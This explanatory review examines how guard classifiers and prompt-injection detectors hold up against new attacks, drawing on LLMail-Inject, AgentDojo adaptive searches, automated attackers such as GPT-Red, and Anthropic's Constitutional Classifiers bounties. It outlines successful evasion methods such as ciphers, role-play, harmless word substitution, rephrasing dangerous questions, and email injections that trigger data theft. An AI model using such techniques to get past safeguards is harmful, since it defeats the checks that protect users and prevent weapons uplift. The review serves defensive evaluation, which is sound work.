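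The three most accurate guards, however, did perform worse on the unseen prompts. Qwen3Guard went from catching nine in ten harmful prompts to about one in three, and the catch rates of WildGuard and the newer Granite Guardian fell by nearly half. The new figures are imprecise because they come from only 135 harmful prompts, but sampling error can't explain drops this large.

The corrected figures also weaken the case for choosing the guard with the smallest gap. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B caught about half of the harmful prompts in each group, but it got a third of the harmless ones wrong. It correctly flagged 49.9% of harmful prompts, and Young writes that it allowed only 12.5%. That would leave about 38% with no verdict Young's program could read, so the guard's score partly reflects how the program handled unclear answers. The newer Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B caught about as many new attacks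 and was right on 88% of harmless prompts, which makes it the better choice of the two despite its 38-point gap.

### Why the best guards lost so much

Alibaba could plausibly have trained Qwen3Guard on the jailbreaks from 2022 and 2023, which had been public for years before the model's release. Other developers have used them for training. *GuardNet* (Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues, 2026), for instance, lists the same collection among the training data for one version of its classifier. Young's 145 prompts, however, were new, so no guard could have been trained on them.

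But a guard's accuracy can drop like this even if it hasn't memorised any test prompts. Some developers keep training and test examples apart by using each dataset's official split. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) does this, and also uses datasets that were absent from training. An official split prevents direct copying, but its two parts still share a style. On one collection, Fomin's classifier was right 94.5% of the time on the official test split, but only 69.1% when the whole collection was left out of training. On another, the figures were 97.9% and 96.7%. Unfamiliar material alone can therefore lower accuracy by 25 points, though the size of the drop depends heavily on the collection.

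Fomin tried seven standard techniques for making a classifier less dependent on the source of its training data, such as giving underrepresented sources more weight. The effect on accuracy ranged from a loss of 1.75 points to a gain of 0.7, so none came close to eliminating the gap.

The results also depend on how the new prompts were labelled. Young's published examples include a customer who asks for a late refund because a grandmother has died, and a question about which household chemicals should never be mixed. The second is a "boundary case". Young reports how often guards wrongly allowed such cases, so the study evidently counted them as harmful, though many people would want a chatbot to answer the question about chemicals. The annotators agreed closely on the labels, but they applied Young's policy, while each guard applied its developer's. For example, none of Qwen3Guard's nine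 categories of harm obviously covers asking a shop for a refund.

Differences in policy can change scores substantially. Alibaba's team scored the same Qwen3Guard model twice on public benchmarks, counting its "controversial" verdicts first as unsafe and then as safe. The F1 score fell from 91.4 to 76.0 on one benchmark and rose from 68.8 to 81.3 on another. Borderline requests in professional language might receive a "controversial" verdict. Young's description of the scoring mentions only safe and unsafe verdicts for this kind of output, so some of Qwen3Guard's apparent misses could be prompts it marked as controversial.

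None of this isolates the effect of synthetic training data. The public set includes hundreds of jailbreaks written by people, and Qwen3Guard caught about 90% of the harmful prompts in that set. It did badly on new prompts that were also written by people. The two sets of prompts differ in age, style, difficulty and labelling, but not clearly in whether a person or a machine wrote them. The ten guards also differ in size, policy and underlying model, so their ranking doesn't show how much their training data contributed. Young's result is good evidence that a high score on public jailbreaks is a poor predictor of how well a guard handles disguised requests, but it doesn't show much about why.

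### A perfect score followed by zero

Neves and colleagues report what looks like a much clearer case of memorisation. They compared their own small classifier with several others, including a prompt-injection detector from ProtectAI. That detector had an F1 score of 1.000 on 50 prompts that a language model had written for the study, but 0.000 on 200 requests from JailbreakBench. The researchers conclude that it had memorised public attack patterns and couldn't generalise to attacks published after its release.

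The zero can't be right as described. Half of the 200 requests are harmful and half are harmless. Neves and colleagues say that they tried a range of thresholds and reported the best F1 score. A threshold low enough to flag everything would catch all the harmful requests with a precision of 50%, which gives

F1 = (2 × 0.5 × 1) / (0.5 + 1) = 0.667.

Flagging every request scores 0.667, so the detector's best score over all thresholds must be at least that high. The reported zero probably comes from a single fixed threshold or from a range that excluded low thresholds. The detector's AUC on the same requests was 0.600, so its scores separated harmful from harmless requests slightly better than chance. One version of the team's own classifier also scored exactly 0.667, and the final version scored 0.714 while wrongly flagging 53% of harmless requests.

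The two tests also measure different things. The 50 generated prompts included prompt injections and jailbreaks, which are attempts to manipulate a model. The JailbreakBench requests ask for something harmful without any manipulation, and a prompt-injection detector is not designed to flag them. Fomin found that the same ProtectAI detector caught 0% of plain harmful requests, so a score near zero should be expected even if the detector had memorised nothing.

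The dates are also a problem, because the requests were already public when the detector was released. The paper introducing JailbreakBench appeared in April 2024, and *SingGuard-NSFA* puts the detector's release in May 2024. The detector may still have memorised some attacks, and Fomin found that it caught only 8% of instructions hidden in other material, a poor result on its intended task. But the fall from 1.000 to 0.000 is evidence of a mismatch between the detector and the test.

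### Who wrote the attacks

Machine-written prompts are not always easier for a guard to classify than human-written ones. *NodeSyn* (2026) compares self-harm requests written by people with requests from a generator designed to produce varied and complex situations. One guard classified 13.69% of the human-written requests as safe, and 56.35% of the generated ones. Some of the generated requests may have been subtle enough that "safe" was the right label, which would exaggerate the difference.

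Changing a classifier's training sources can greatly affect its performance. Neves and colleagues had to retrain theirs after a licence check ruled out some of their datasets. Its F1 score fell by about 0.16, and training for longer on the remaining data recovered only 0.02. They attribute the loss to a narrower range of attacks. Before the check, they had added jailbreaks people had posted online, entries from games in which players try to trick a model, and conversations from human red teaming. Removing datasets also changes the topics, the labels and usually the number of examples, so the lower score might suggest, but does not show, that human attacks are hard to replace.

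A cleaner experiment would train two guards from the same base model, with the same policy, topics, number of examples and labelling process. People would write the training attacks for one guard, and a language model would write them for the other. New attackers would try to beat both without knowing which was which. None of the studies here does this. Lakara and colleagues come closest to changing a single factor, but both of their methods use generated attacks. Bartolo and colleagues' earlier experiment on question answering used live attackers, but it added generated questions to human ones, so the amount of training data changed along with its source.

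## Prompt-injection detectors in public attack competitions

Entrants in a public attack competition can submit an attack, see whether it worked, change it and try again, often hundreds of times. A competition therefore shows how much work it takes people to find an attack that a detector misses. A static test set like Young's can't show this, because nobody can rewrite a prompt after a guard has caught it.

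Prompt injection suits this format because a program can check whether an assistant took an action its user never asked for. (Jailbreaks are harder to score, though Anthropic has run a bug bounty for its own classifiers.)

### An inbox to attack

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition built around a simulated email assistant. Entrants wrote an email to the assistant's imaginary user. The user then asked for a summary of recent mail or the answer to a question, and a language model, either Phi-3 or GPT-4o-mini, read the relevant emails and replied. An entrant succeeded if their email made the model send a particular message to a particular address.

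The competition had four levels. On the first two, the assistant always read the entrant's email, along with one or nine others. On the last two, the email had to match the user's question well enough for the assistant to retrieve it. On the fourth, the outgoing message also had to contain a profit forecast stolen from another email.

The first phase ran from December 2024 to February 2025 and drew 370,724 submissions from 292 teams. A second phase that spring brought the totals to 839 participants and 461,640 submissions. Entrants knew which defence they faced and roughly how it worked, and failed attempts carried no penalty. After each attempt, they learned whether a detector had flagged the email and how close the assistant had come to sending the right message, but they couldn't see the assistant's reply.

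Entrants faced one of these defences, or all of them together:

- Prompt Shield, a text classifier that Microsoft trained on a proprietary dataset;
- TaskTracker, a simple classifier that compares a language model's internal activations before and after it reads the emails;
- a judge, which was a language model with instructions to look for injections but no special training;
- spotlighting, which marks the text of the emails and tells the assistant not to follow instructions found there.

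TaskTracker's training attacks were the most clearly synthetic. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, had GPT-4 write sentences that lead up to an instruction, combined these with harmless instructions from existing datasets, and inserted them into ordinary paragraphs. They left out jailbreaks and malicious instructions so that the detector would learn to detect any instruction in the wrong place. Its AUC was above 0.99 on a test set with kinds of attack absent from its training data.

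### Few submissions worked, but many teams got through

About 3,000 submissions in the first phase (0.8%) succeeded completely, but each team needed only one success. The table shows what share of the teams that tried each defence on the fourth level with GPT-4o-mini eventually beat it. The average number of tries covers all four levels, but only the teams that succeeded. The last two columns come from tests that Abdelnabi and colleagues later ran on the first phase's working attacks and on 1,000 real business emails.

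| Defence | Teams that beat it | Tries before first success | Collected attacks caught | Ordinary emails flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Shield | 60% | 89 | 60% | 0% |
| Spotlighting | 53% | – | – | – |
| TaskTracker | 44% | 159 | 76% | 4% |
| Judge | 32% | 506 | 99.4% | 5% |
| All combined | 17% | – | 99.8% (detectors only) | 10% |

The judge caught 99.4% of the collected attacks, yet almost a third of the teams got past it. Many of the collected attacks were aimed at other defences, so replaying them is close to using a static test set. In the replay, Prompt Shield missed about 66 times as many attacks as the judge, but successful teams needed only about six times as many tries to beat the judge as to beat Prompt Shield. Part of the effort against both detectors went into making the assistant obey, which teams had to do whichever detector they faced. Even so, a developer who relied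 on the replayed attacks would have greatly overestimated how much harder the judge was to beat.

The number of tries also varied widely between teams. For Prompt Shield, the standard deviation was 426 tries, nearly five times the mean of 89, so a few teams with very long runs must have pulled the average up. Many teams probably needed far fewer tries than the mean.

The detectors made attacks harder to write. Of the emails that a detector flagged, 19% got the assistant to try to send a message, compared with 4% of those that no detector flagged. Abdelnabi and colleagues see a trade-off between avoiding detection and controlling the assistant. The difference may be exaggerated, because some entrants sent harmless emails to learn how a detector behaved.

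### Combining defences, then strengthening them

Combining all the defences roughly halved the share of teams that got through, compared with the judge alone. It also doubled the false-positive rate to 10%, which Abdelnabi and colleagues consider too high for real use. At that rate, someone who receives 50 legitimate emails a day would have about five flagged as attacks.

The detectors' mistakes also overlapped. Prompt Shield missed 39.6% of the collected attacks and TaskTracker missed 23.9%. Both missed 11%, slightly more than the 9.5% expected if their misses were independent. The overlap was small for this pair, so each detector caught many attacks that the other missed. Adding the other detectors to the judge reduced the share of missed attacks only from 0.6% to 0.2%.

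For the second phase, the organisers strengthened the defences using what they had seen in the first. They updated Prompt Shield, ran TaskTracker on newer language models and added a blocklist of earlier attacks and their paraphrases. They also had a language model rewrite the judge's instructions using the attacks that had got past the judge. Nobody then beat the combined defences on GPT-4o-mini, but at least three teams beat them on one level that used the weaker Phi-3.

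This is encouraging, but the second phase was shorter and drew fewer new teams. Its 90,916 submissions were also spread across 24 combinations of level, model and defence, an average of about 3,800 each. The organisers changed so much at once that they can't tell which change helped most.

Results for the individual detectors show more clearly how attackers adapted. The original Prompt Shield caught 60% of the working attacks from the first phase but only 42% of those from the second. The updated version caught 49% of the second group, recovering 7 of the 18 percentage points lost. The judge's miss rate rose from 0.6% to 3.5%.

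By contrast, even the original version of TaskTracker caught more attacks in the second phase (90%) than in the first (76%). This may be because the assistant had stronger instructions to ignore commands in emails in the second phase, so a successful attack had to change the model's behaviour more forcefully, which may have left a clearer trace in its activations. If so, a detector trained without any real attacks can still work well when attackers change their wording. But 44% of teams had already beaten TaskTracker on the fourth level of the first phase.

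### Four trained detectors against tailored attacks

The 12 defences in Nasr and colleagues' study included four trained detectors. Three of them learned from mixtures that contained known attacks:

- ProtectAI's detector learned from public datasets and custom injections based on research and community feedback, according to a developer's reply to timesler, in *Details of training dataset(s)*.
- Prompt Guard 2 learned from open datasets, synthetic injections and red-teaming data from earlier versions, according to Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M*.
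- PIGuard, which Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, introduced under its earlier name, learned from 20 open datasets. Of its 15,666 injection examples, its developers generated 435 with GPT-4o-mini to cover neglected file formats.

The fourth, Google's Model Armor, is proprietary.

Nasr and colleagues tested the detectors on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent does simulated office and travel tasks. Their automated search used a language model to write candidate injections, scored their results and rewrote the most promising candidates, with up to 800 queries per scenario. The search had access to the detector's confidence score, which few real attackers would have. The table compares this search with AgentDojo's standard fixed attack, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent.

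| Detector | Fixed attack succeeds | Search succeeds | Median queries when search succeeds | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| ProtectAI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| Prompt Guard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

PIGuard was the hardest to beat, but the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it as without it. Li and Liu had designed it to reduce false alarms. They had found that other open detectors scored below 60% on harmless sentences containing words common in attacks, such as "ignore". Their fix evidently didn't work on the long documents and tool outputs that an agent reads.

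With GPT-5 Mini as the agent, the fixed attack never succeeded, even without a detector. The search succeeded in 75% of scenarios without a detector and in 49% with PIGuard.

Nasr and colleagues also held a competition for human attackers, with 40 challenges, more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Entrants could watch the agent's actions and revise their text after each try. Together they beat every challenge. The organisers gave $200 for the shortest successful attack on each challenge, so people had a reason to keep trying after someone had succeeded.

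The contest paired each defended challenge with an undefended version of the same task. Submissions often had a higher success rate when a detector was present. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate was 9.3% without Prompt Guard and 23.8% with it. The rate rose in nine of the twelve pairings of a model with Prompt Guard or ProtectAI's detector. The detectors probably weren't helping the attackers. Entrants could reuse attacks that had worked elsewhere and resubmit variations of a successful one, so the success rate per submission partly reflects how they spent their time. Abdelnabi and colleagues counted teams rather than submissions for this reason.

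The two studies differ somewhat on whether combining detectors helps. Nasr and colleagues argue that adding more filters doesn't solve the underlying problem, because their attacks also got past combinations of filters. *LLMail-Inject* suggests that combinations can help a lot, but its entrants saw only whether a detector had flagged an email, not how close its score was to the threshold.

### Have automated attackers caught up with people?

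In 2025, the automated search was already about as good as a committed individual, though not as good as hundreds of people combined. On the 29 scenarios that both the contest and the search had covered, at least one person succeeded every time, while a single run of the search succeeded in 69%. Only three entrants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75% of them, and the other two did worse than the search.

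By mid-2026, a stronger program had reversed the result on one set of tasks. The tasks came from a competition run by the security company Gray Swan and described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). The competition's 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Between 0.5% and 8.5% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model. OpenAI then gave its trained attacker, GPT-Red, the same kinds of scenario with GPT-5.1 as the target. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that it succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for people.

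That gap is large, but *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a difference in average success rates, so the crowd as a whole may have broken more than 13% of the scenarios. Nasr and colleagues, by contrast, counted a scenario as broken if anyone broke it. GPT-Red could also test its attacks on the target before submitting one. The target was a language model rather than a separate detector, so the result doesn't show how GPT-Red would do against a detector like PIGuard.

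Wallace and colleagues caution that GPT-Red isn't better than people at everything, since people may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that it never generates. Some evidence suggests that other automated attackers share this limit. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) cites a test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, but in only 36% when the attacker had to concentrate on one family of techniques. The general attacker had evidently left a weakness largely unexplored.

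Training on automated attacks can be counterproductive if the attacks vary too little. Damianakis and Psounis cite an experiment in which the added training attacks clustered around two templates. After that training, an unseen family of attacks succeeded 30.7% of the time, up from 25.7%.

Researchers and companies still pay people to attack their systems. *Render Before Reading* (2026) tests a defence that turns text into images before a model reads it. For that paper, seven experts spent 144 hours devising attacks, at a cost of about $20,000. Of their 2,894 attack strategies, 386 worked against at least one model, with or without the defence, or about one every 22 minutes. Gray Swan keeps repeating its competition, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a three-week public bug bounty against agents in commercial use. The best automated attackers now seem to beat most people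 on fixed tasks where success is easy to measure. It is still unclear whether they can replace a large group of people looking for new attacks.

### The case for an imperfect detector

Defenders can reasonably object that these competitions make attacks too easy. Dziemian and colleagues let entrants see the agent's earlier conversation and the exact action they had to make it take. They describe their results as an upper bound on agents' vulnerability to such attacks, not an estimate of how often real attacks succeed. Damianakis and Psounis make a similar point about their test, adding that real attackers risk being caught each time they fail.

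A detector can therefore be useful even if a determined attacker will eventually beat it. In *LLMail-Inject*, successful teams needed an average of 506 tries to beat the judge. An email provider should notice if one sender makes hundreds of suspicious attempts on the same inbox. Nasr and colleagues also consider detectors useful for stopping unsophisticated attackers.

The extra effort protects a service much less if attackers can practise elsewhere. Anyone can download Prompt Guard, PIGuard or ProtectAI's detector and test attacks on it privately, so the service may receive only the last attempt. An attacker could also open an account with an email assistant and test messages on it, as spammers once did with mail filters. Attacks written for one model can also work on another. When Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed attacks from the competition against GPT-4o, which entrants had never faced,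 58% made the assistant try to send a message.

In the AgentDojo test, PIGuard raised the median number of queries from 13 to 46, which might delay a person but would hardly slow an automated attacker. A contest with $20,000 in prizes also doesn't show how much a criminal would spend to get into a company's accounts, so even a generous competition may underestimate the most serious attackers.

OpenAI treats prompt injection as a long-term problem and compares it to online scams, which people keep changing as defences improve. After its automated attackers found a new class of injections against its Atlas browser, OpenAI released a newly trained model and strengthened the safeguards around it. A detector that delays attackers can give the developer more time to make such repairs.

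## Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, 2025

The detectors in those competitions had to catch any instruction an attacker might hide in an email or a document. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers have the narrower job of stopping people from getting detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Language models wrote the harmful examples that the classifiers learned from. Anthropic then paid people to attack a prototype for two months in 2024, and invited the public to attack another version for a week in February 2025.

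### From written rules to training examples

The work starts with a written policy, which Anthropic calls a constitution. Sharma and colleagues published one on chemical weapons. It forbids help with acquiring, making, preparing or delivering the most tightly controlled chemicals, and with evading the controls on buying them. The list of allowed topics is much longer and covers harmless chemistry such as food preservation, harmless subjects unrelated to chemistry, and crimes unrelated to chemistry, such as counterfeiting. Those crimes are on the list because this classifier only had to catch requests about chemical weapons, and the main model's own safety training deals with requests about crimes like counterfeiting.

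The researchers turned the constitution into training data much as HaloGuard's developers later did. A model without refusal training wrote requests and answers for both lists, and programs then filtered, translated, paraphrased and disguised them, sometimes combining several known jailbreak techniques. The researchers also generated more attacks with automated red teaming and added ordinary harmless requests and answers.

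Examples generated from the allowed list helped the classifiers catch attacks as well as avoid false alarms. Adding them to the general pool of harmless text improved robustness by over 40%. A classifier that recognises harmless chemistry gives it lower scores, so the developer can lower the threshold to catch more attacks without flagging more harmless chemistry.

In the automated red teaming, a model reads descriptions of known jailbreak techniques, outlines a long conversation, and fills in each part. Many of the attacks that seemed to succeed had drifted from the original question, and training on them made the classifiers worse, so the researchers kept an attack only if the answer it produced overlapped with the answer an unguarded model would have given. They added about as many harmless questions on dangerous subjects, such as whether chemical weapons are illegal. Together, these attacks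 and questions generally made up less than 2% of the training data. The later, usable version left out both the attacks and the questions, because the harmless questions were too close to the forbidden categories. Its preparation for jailbreaks came mostly from applying known techniques.

### A score at every token

The input classifier is a language model fine-tuned to complete a sentence stating whether a conversation is harmful. The output classifier has to score an answer while the main model is still writing it, so it has an extra layer that computes a number at each token. A sigmoid function converts that number into a value s between 0 and 1. This design was less accurate than sentence completion, but it made streaming simpler.

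For an answer of T tokens with the label y (harmful or harmless), the training loss is

L = λ × L_NTP + Σ L_BCE(y, p_k), summed over k = 1 to T.

Here p_k is the classifier's estimate, after k tokens, of the probability that the complete answer is harmful. L_BCE is binary cross-entropy, which equals −ln p_k for a harmful answer and −ln(1 − p_k) for a harmless one. L_NTP is the usual penalty for predicting the next token badly. This penalty discourages overfitting, and λ sets its weight.

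Each training label describes a whole answer, so even the harmless opening of a harmful answer counts as harmful. But many harmless answers open the same way. If 10% of the training answers with a certain opening are harmful, the loss is lowest when the classifier gives that opening a score of 0.1. The score can then rise or fall as the answer becomes more specific.

The estimate p_k can be either the current score or the highest score so far. The highest score is closer to how the guard works in practice, because the system can't take back a decision to stop an answer. Suppose a harmless answer of four tokens gets the scores 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Using the current score, the four penalties add up to 1.9. Using the highest score so far, which is 0.1 and then 0.8 three times, they add up to 4.9, so training works harder to remove a single false alarm. But only the highest-scoring token then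 affects the training, which can make it unstable. The researchers therefore moved gradually from one to the other:

p_k = (1 − ω) × s_k + ω × max(s_1, …, s_k)

The weight ω starts at 0 and reaches 1 three quarters of the way through training.

A classifier that stops an answer partway through can still act too late. The later version blocked 96.7% of 10,000 answers to jailbreak prompts. In 117 cases (about 1.2%), a judge model rated the text before the cut as already harmful.

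### Two months of paid attacks

Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* announced rewards of up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Anthropic invited 405 people through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounty programmes. An estimated 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked at least three of them. The participants knew how the system was built. Both the classifiers and the model they guarded were versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

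Each participant had the same ten questions and looked for one strategy that would get answers to all of them. A language model graded the answers against a list of key details the researchers had taken from an unguarded model's answers. An answer passed if it scored at least half as high as the unguarded model's average. For most of the programme, participants learned which of their answers had passed and could resubmit once.

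Participants submitted 113 reports, and Sharma and colleagues analysed the 85 that were relevant and not replaced by a resubmission. None had passing answers to all ten questions, and nine had passing answers to more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report answered more than five questions, and no participant answered more than six across all their reports. Four reports answered the hardest question, and over 30 answered the easiest.

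One report at first seemed to contain answers to all ten, but an engineering mistake had let participants read up to 128 tokens after the output classifier flagged an answer. Such a mistake can make a safeguard fail even if the classifier is right every time.

The researchers estimated from usage logs that participants spent 4,720 hours on the attacks, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. They calibrated the estimate using the hours that 69 participants reported, which may be too high.

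The best reports mostly used two methods. Participants rephrased a dangerous question as one about an innocent material, or they got the model to write very long answers so that some of the text matched the grader's list. The researchers found that many high-scoring answers lacked the context needed to act on them, so the grading probably made the attacks look more successful than they were. But participants had no reason to improve an answer once it had passed. Anthropic paid about $92,000 for reports, or roughly $20 per hour of work, and someone with a serious use for the answers might have tried harder.

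None of the best reports used the well-known universal jailbreaks that work on models without classifiers, so the prototype had at least made attacks anyone could copy from the internet much less useful.

But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public chatbot. A classifier that blocked everything would have done even better in the bounty. Such a strict threshold leaves little room for the most successful disguises, which make a harmful question look like one about an innocent material and so work only if the classifier allows innocent questions. At this threshold, classifiers trained on synthetic data held off skilled people in the bounty, but the prototype refused too much ordinary traffic for any company to offer it to customers.

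### What each classifier added

To see which part of the system stopped the attacks, the researchers took a random 10% of the participants' queries and replayed them against different combinations of defences:

| System | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Model without safety training | about 16% |
| Model with safety training | about 14% |
| Safety training and input classifier | 2% |
| Safety training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

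Only 16% of attempts succeeded against a model with no defences, probably because participants had disguised their questions so heavily that even a model that answered them left out the details the grader checked for. Safety training made little difference to the success rate, but the two classifiers together cut it by about 96%.

The input classifier seems to have provided most of the protection, but the participants had written these prompts to get past both classifiers. People who faced only the input classifier would not have needed to disguise the answers, and might well have succeeded more than 2% of the time.

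The researchers also replayed the queries against classifiers trained with improved methods to cover the same kinds of weapons. These let through even fewer attacks than the prototype, with a false-positive rate of about 1.74% on Claude.ai traffic, so the strict threshold was not the only thing stopping the recorded attacks. But the recorded attacks are a static test set for the new classifiers, and the researchers caution that nobody had tried to beat those classifiers specifically.

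### A version that people could use

The main test of the improved methods used the chemical-weapons constitution. The researchers trained the classifiers for this test from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller and cheaper model, with more data, more kinds of rewording and a longer list of allowed topics. Human red teamers had not targeted this version either, so its results come from attacks a program assembled.

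The program combined published jailbreaks, techniques from Anthropic's own red teaming, and changes such as ciphers and translation, and applied them to ten questions about chemical weapons. The researchers kept only the prompts that got a harmful answer from an unguarded model. They also built a held-out set of 5,681 prompts using techniques the classifiers had not been trained on, including some designed to get past classifiers.

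Claude 3.5 Sonnet blocked 14% of the machine-composed attacks with its safety training alone and over 95% with the classifiers added. The researchers had chosen the thresholds partly by how many attacks the classifiers caught in their jailbreak dataset, which could slightly inflate the result. But they had only two thresholds to set, so there was little room for overfitting. No single technique got answers to all ten questions, which the researchers took as a sign that the classifiers would also protect against universal jailbreaks.

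In a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, the refusal rate was 0.38 percentage points higher with the classifiers, or about 19 more refused conversations, which was not statistically significant. Running the model with the classifiers took 23.7% more computation than running it alone.

This version of the classifiers would have frustrated chemists, even though the average user would hardly have noticed it. In real chatbot conversations about chemistry, the classifiers blocked 3.4% in addition to the 3.6% that the model already refused. They wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, and 26% of those in GPQA, a test written for specialists. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes while catching the same share of attacks.

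### More data, larger models and more variety

The researchers also measured how model size and training data affect the share of attacks caught at a fixed false-positive rate. They trained models of five sizes as classifiers on the same data, and the larger ones caught more attacks. For input classifiers, a larger model also narrowed the gap in detection between familiar and held-out techniques. Claude 3.5 Haiku improved substantially when trained on more of the data. Using more kinds of rewording and jailbreak technique generally helped too, even in an experiment with only a quarter of the data.

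Output classifiers did better on the held-out attacks than on familiar ones. The researchers suggest this is because the new techniques altered the prompts, which output classifiers don't read. Many of those techniques also degraded the model's answers, which may have made those answers look more suspicious.

Other research gives mixed results on whether more synthetic data helps. *Libra* (2025) describes a guard for Chinese text whose accuracy rose from 83.5% to 86.5% as the amount of synthetic training data grew exponentially. Synthetic data helped most when real prompts were scarce. With the smallest set of real prompts, training on synthetic data first raised the guard's score from 67.5% to 82.5%. But *PSRT* (2025), which describes a way to speed up guard models that reason before they answer, found no significant gain from increasing the training set from 2,500 examples to 40,000. Mazza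 and Levi found that model size matters more for some rules than for others. Larger models kept improving on privacy and health advice, but small models were already close to their limit at spotting repeated messages.

*Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) offers a possible explanation. Checkervarty trained simple classifiers on a language model's internal activations. They needed about 80 synthetic examples to come close to their best score at recognising high-stakes situations, and several times as many for recognising whether a reply followed the user's instructions. Within any single kind of conversation, the classifiers learned both tasks about equally fast, reaching half of their eventual gain with around ten examples. But a classifier trained on one kind of high-stakes conversation recognised the other kinds with an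 AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.80 for following instructions.

If jailbreak techniques carry over to one another as poorly as the instruction examples did, another ten thousand examples of known techniques would add little protection against a new one. That would also fit SingGuard's result, where nearly doubling the generated data barely changed the score. Anthropic's gain from a wider range of techniques is more promising, though a program composed the attacks in that test too. These experiments did not include live attackers, so they don't show whether larger classifiers or larger training sets would also have made human attackers work longer.

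### A week open to the public

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Sharma and colleagues let anyone try to jailbreak a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by Constitutional Classifiers. The challenge had eight levels, each with one question about chemical weapons, and an automated grader showed participants whether an answer was detailed enough to pass. After two days, Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

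In total, 13,960 users sent more than 800,000 messages and spent at least 10,000 hours on the challenge. The 339 who passed at least one level sent more than 300,000 of those messages and spent about 3,700 of those hours.

Nobody passed every level in the first five days. Four participants did in the last two days, and Anthropic judged that one of them (a team of two) had a universal jailbreak. Another's jailbreak was borderline because it fed the model parts of the last answer and needed substantial changes for some other questions. The remaining two got answers to every question, but without a strategy that counted as universal. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

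The most successful strategies used ciphers and other encodings, role-play, harmless words in place of dangerous ones, and prompt injection. The input classifiers had been trained on ciphers, so training on a family of attacks evidently doesn't protect a classifier against every version that people can devise.

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) estimates that each of the four needed at least 33 hours, with an average of 50. Even with a strategy that had worked on seven questions, answering the eighth took at least three more hours. Across the eight questions, the passing answers contained about 69% as many of the details on the grader's list as an unguarded model's answers, though participants usually moved on as soon as they passed. On one question, the passing answers scored slightly higher than the unguarded model's.

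Anthropic points out that real attackers would have a harder time. A novice can't easily tell whether an answer about a chemical weapon is correct, whereas participants learned at once from the grader whether an answer was detailed enough. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, and in normal use it could investigate accounts that kept triggering them. The classifiers run on Anthropic's own systems, so attackers can't practise on them in private, as they can with the prompt-injection detectors that anyone can download.

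### How much effort did the classifiers demand?

The totals of thousands of hours overstate how hard it was to find a jailbreak, because they include the time of hundreds of people, most of whom gave up early or had little chance of succeeding. A skilled attacker in the demonstration needed about 50 hours. That is far more than the 44 minutes contractors took to beat Ziegler and colleagues' filter, although the contractors needed only one failure and these attackers needed eight answers. But 50 hours isn't much for somebody planning a weapons project that would last months.

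The 4,720 hours spent on the 2024 bounty without a universal jailbreak are weaker evidence of the prototype's robustness than they seem, because the 183 active participants averaged only about 26 hours each. That is less than any of the four successful attackers needed in 2025. Some participants must have spent much longer than the average, so this doesn't show that they would have broken the prototype with more time.

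The demonstration's result doesn't mean that the classifiers had weakened over those months, because almost everything else had changed. Participants got much quicker feedback, faced eight questions instead of ten, and attacked a different set of classifiers. The wording of the instructions may also matter. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a language model made 22,500 attacks under instructions that varied in length, detail and other features. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples and less often when they defined the harm. Because the attacker was a language model, the size of the effect may be different for people.

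### From synthetic attacks to human ones

Training on machine-written examples helped against attacks written by people. The best evidence comes from the replayed bounty queries, which people had written to try to beat the same classifiers. Adding the classifiers cut the queries' success rate from 14% to 0.5%. However, the training data was partly human in origin, because people had discovered many of the jailbreak techniques that the programs applied to it. Similarly, people had written the attacks that Bartolo and colleagues' question generator learned from.

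Machine-generated attacks were less useful for predicting what people would find. In the automated test, no technique got the model to answer all ten questions, yet a team found a universal jailbreak within a week of the public demonstration. The classifiers in the test and the demonstration may not have been identical, but both guarded against chemical weapons. The automated test used a fixed set of techniques, while the successful human attackers kept adjusting theirs for dozens of hours.

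Anthropic saw a smaller gap of the same kind in the biology classifiers it prepared for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025. The classifiers blocked 99.7% of 10,000 prompts that combined known jailbreaks with biology questions, and 98.3% of the stronger human attacks saved from earlier bounty testing. They therefore missed the human attacks nearly six times as often, although the two sets also contained different questions. The earlier prototype had blocked 93.1% of the same human attacks. If Anthropic used those attacks during development, the 98.3% may overstate how well the classifiers would block new ones.

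Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of the updated classifiers (*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*). According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), this bounty and other red teaming found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, for which the company had remedies. Further testing exposed weaknesses in the design itself, and Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the system to fix them in *Constitutional Classifiers++*.

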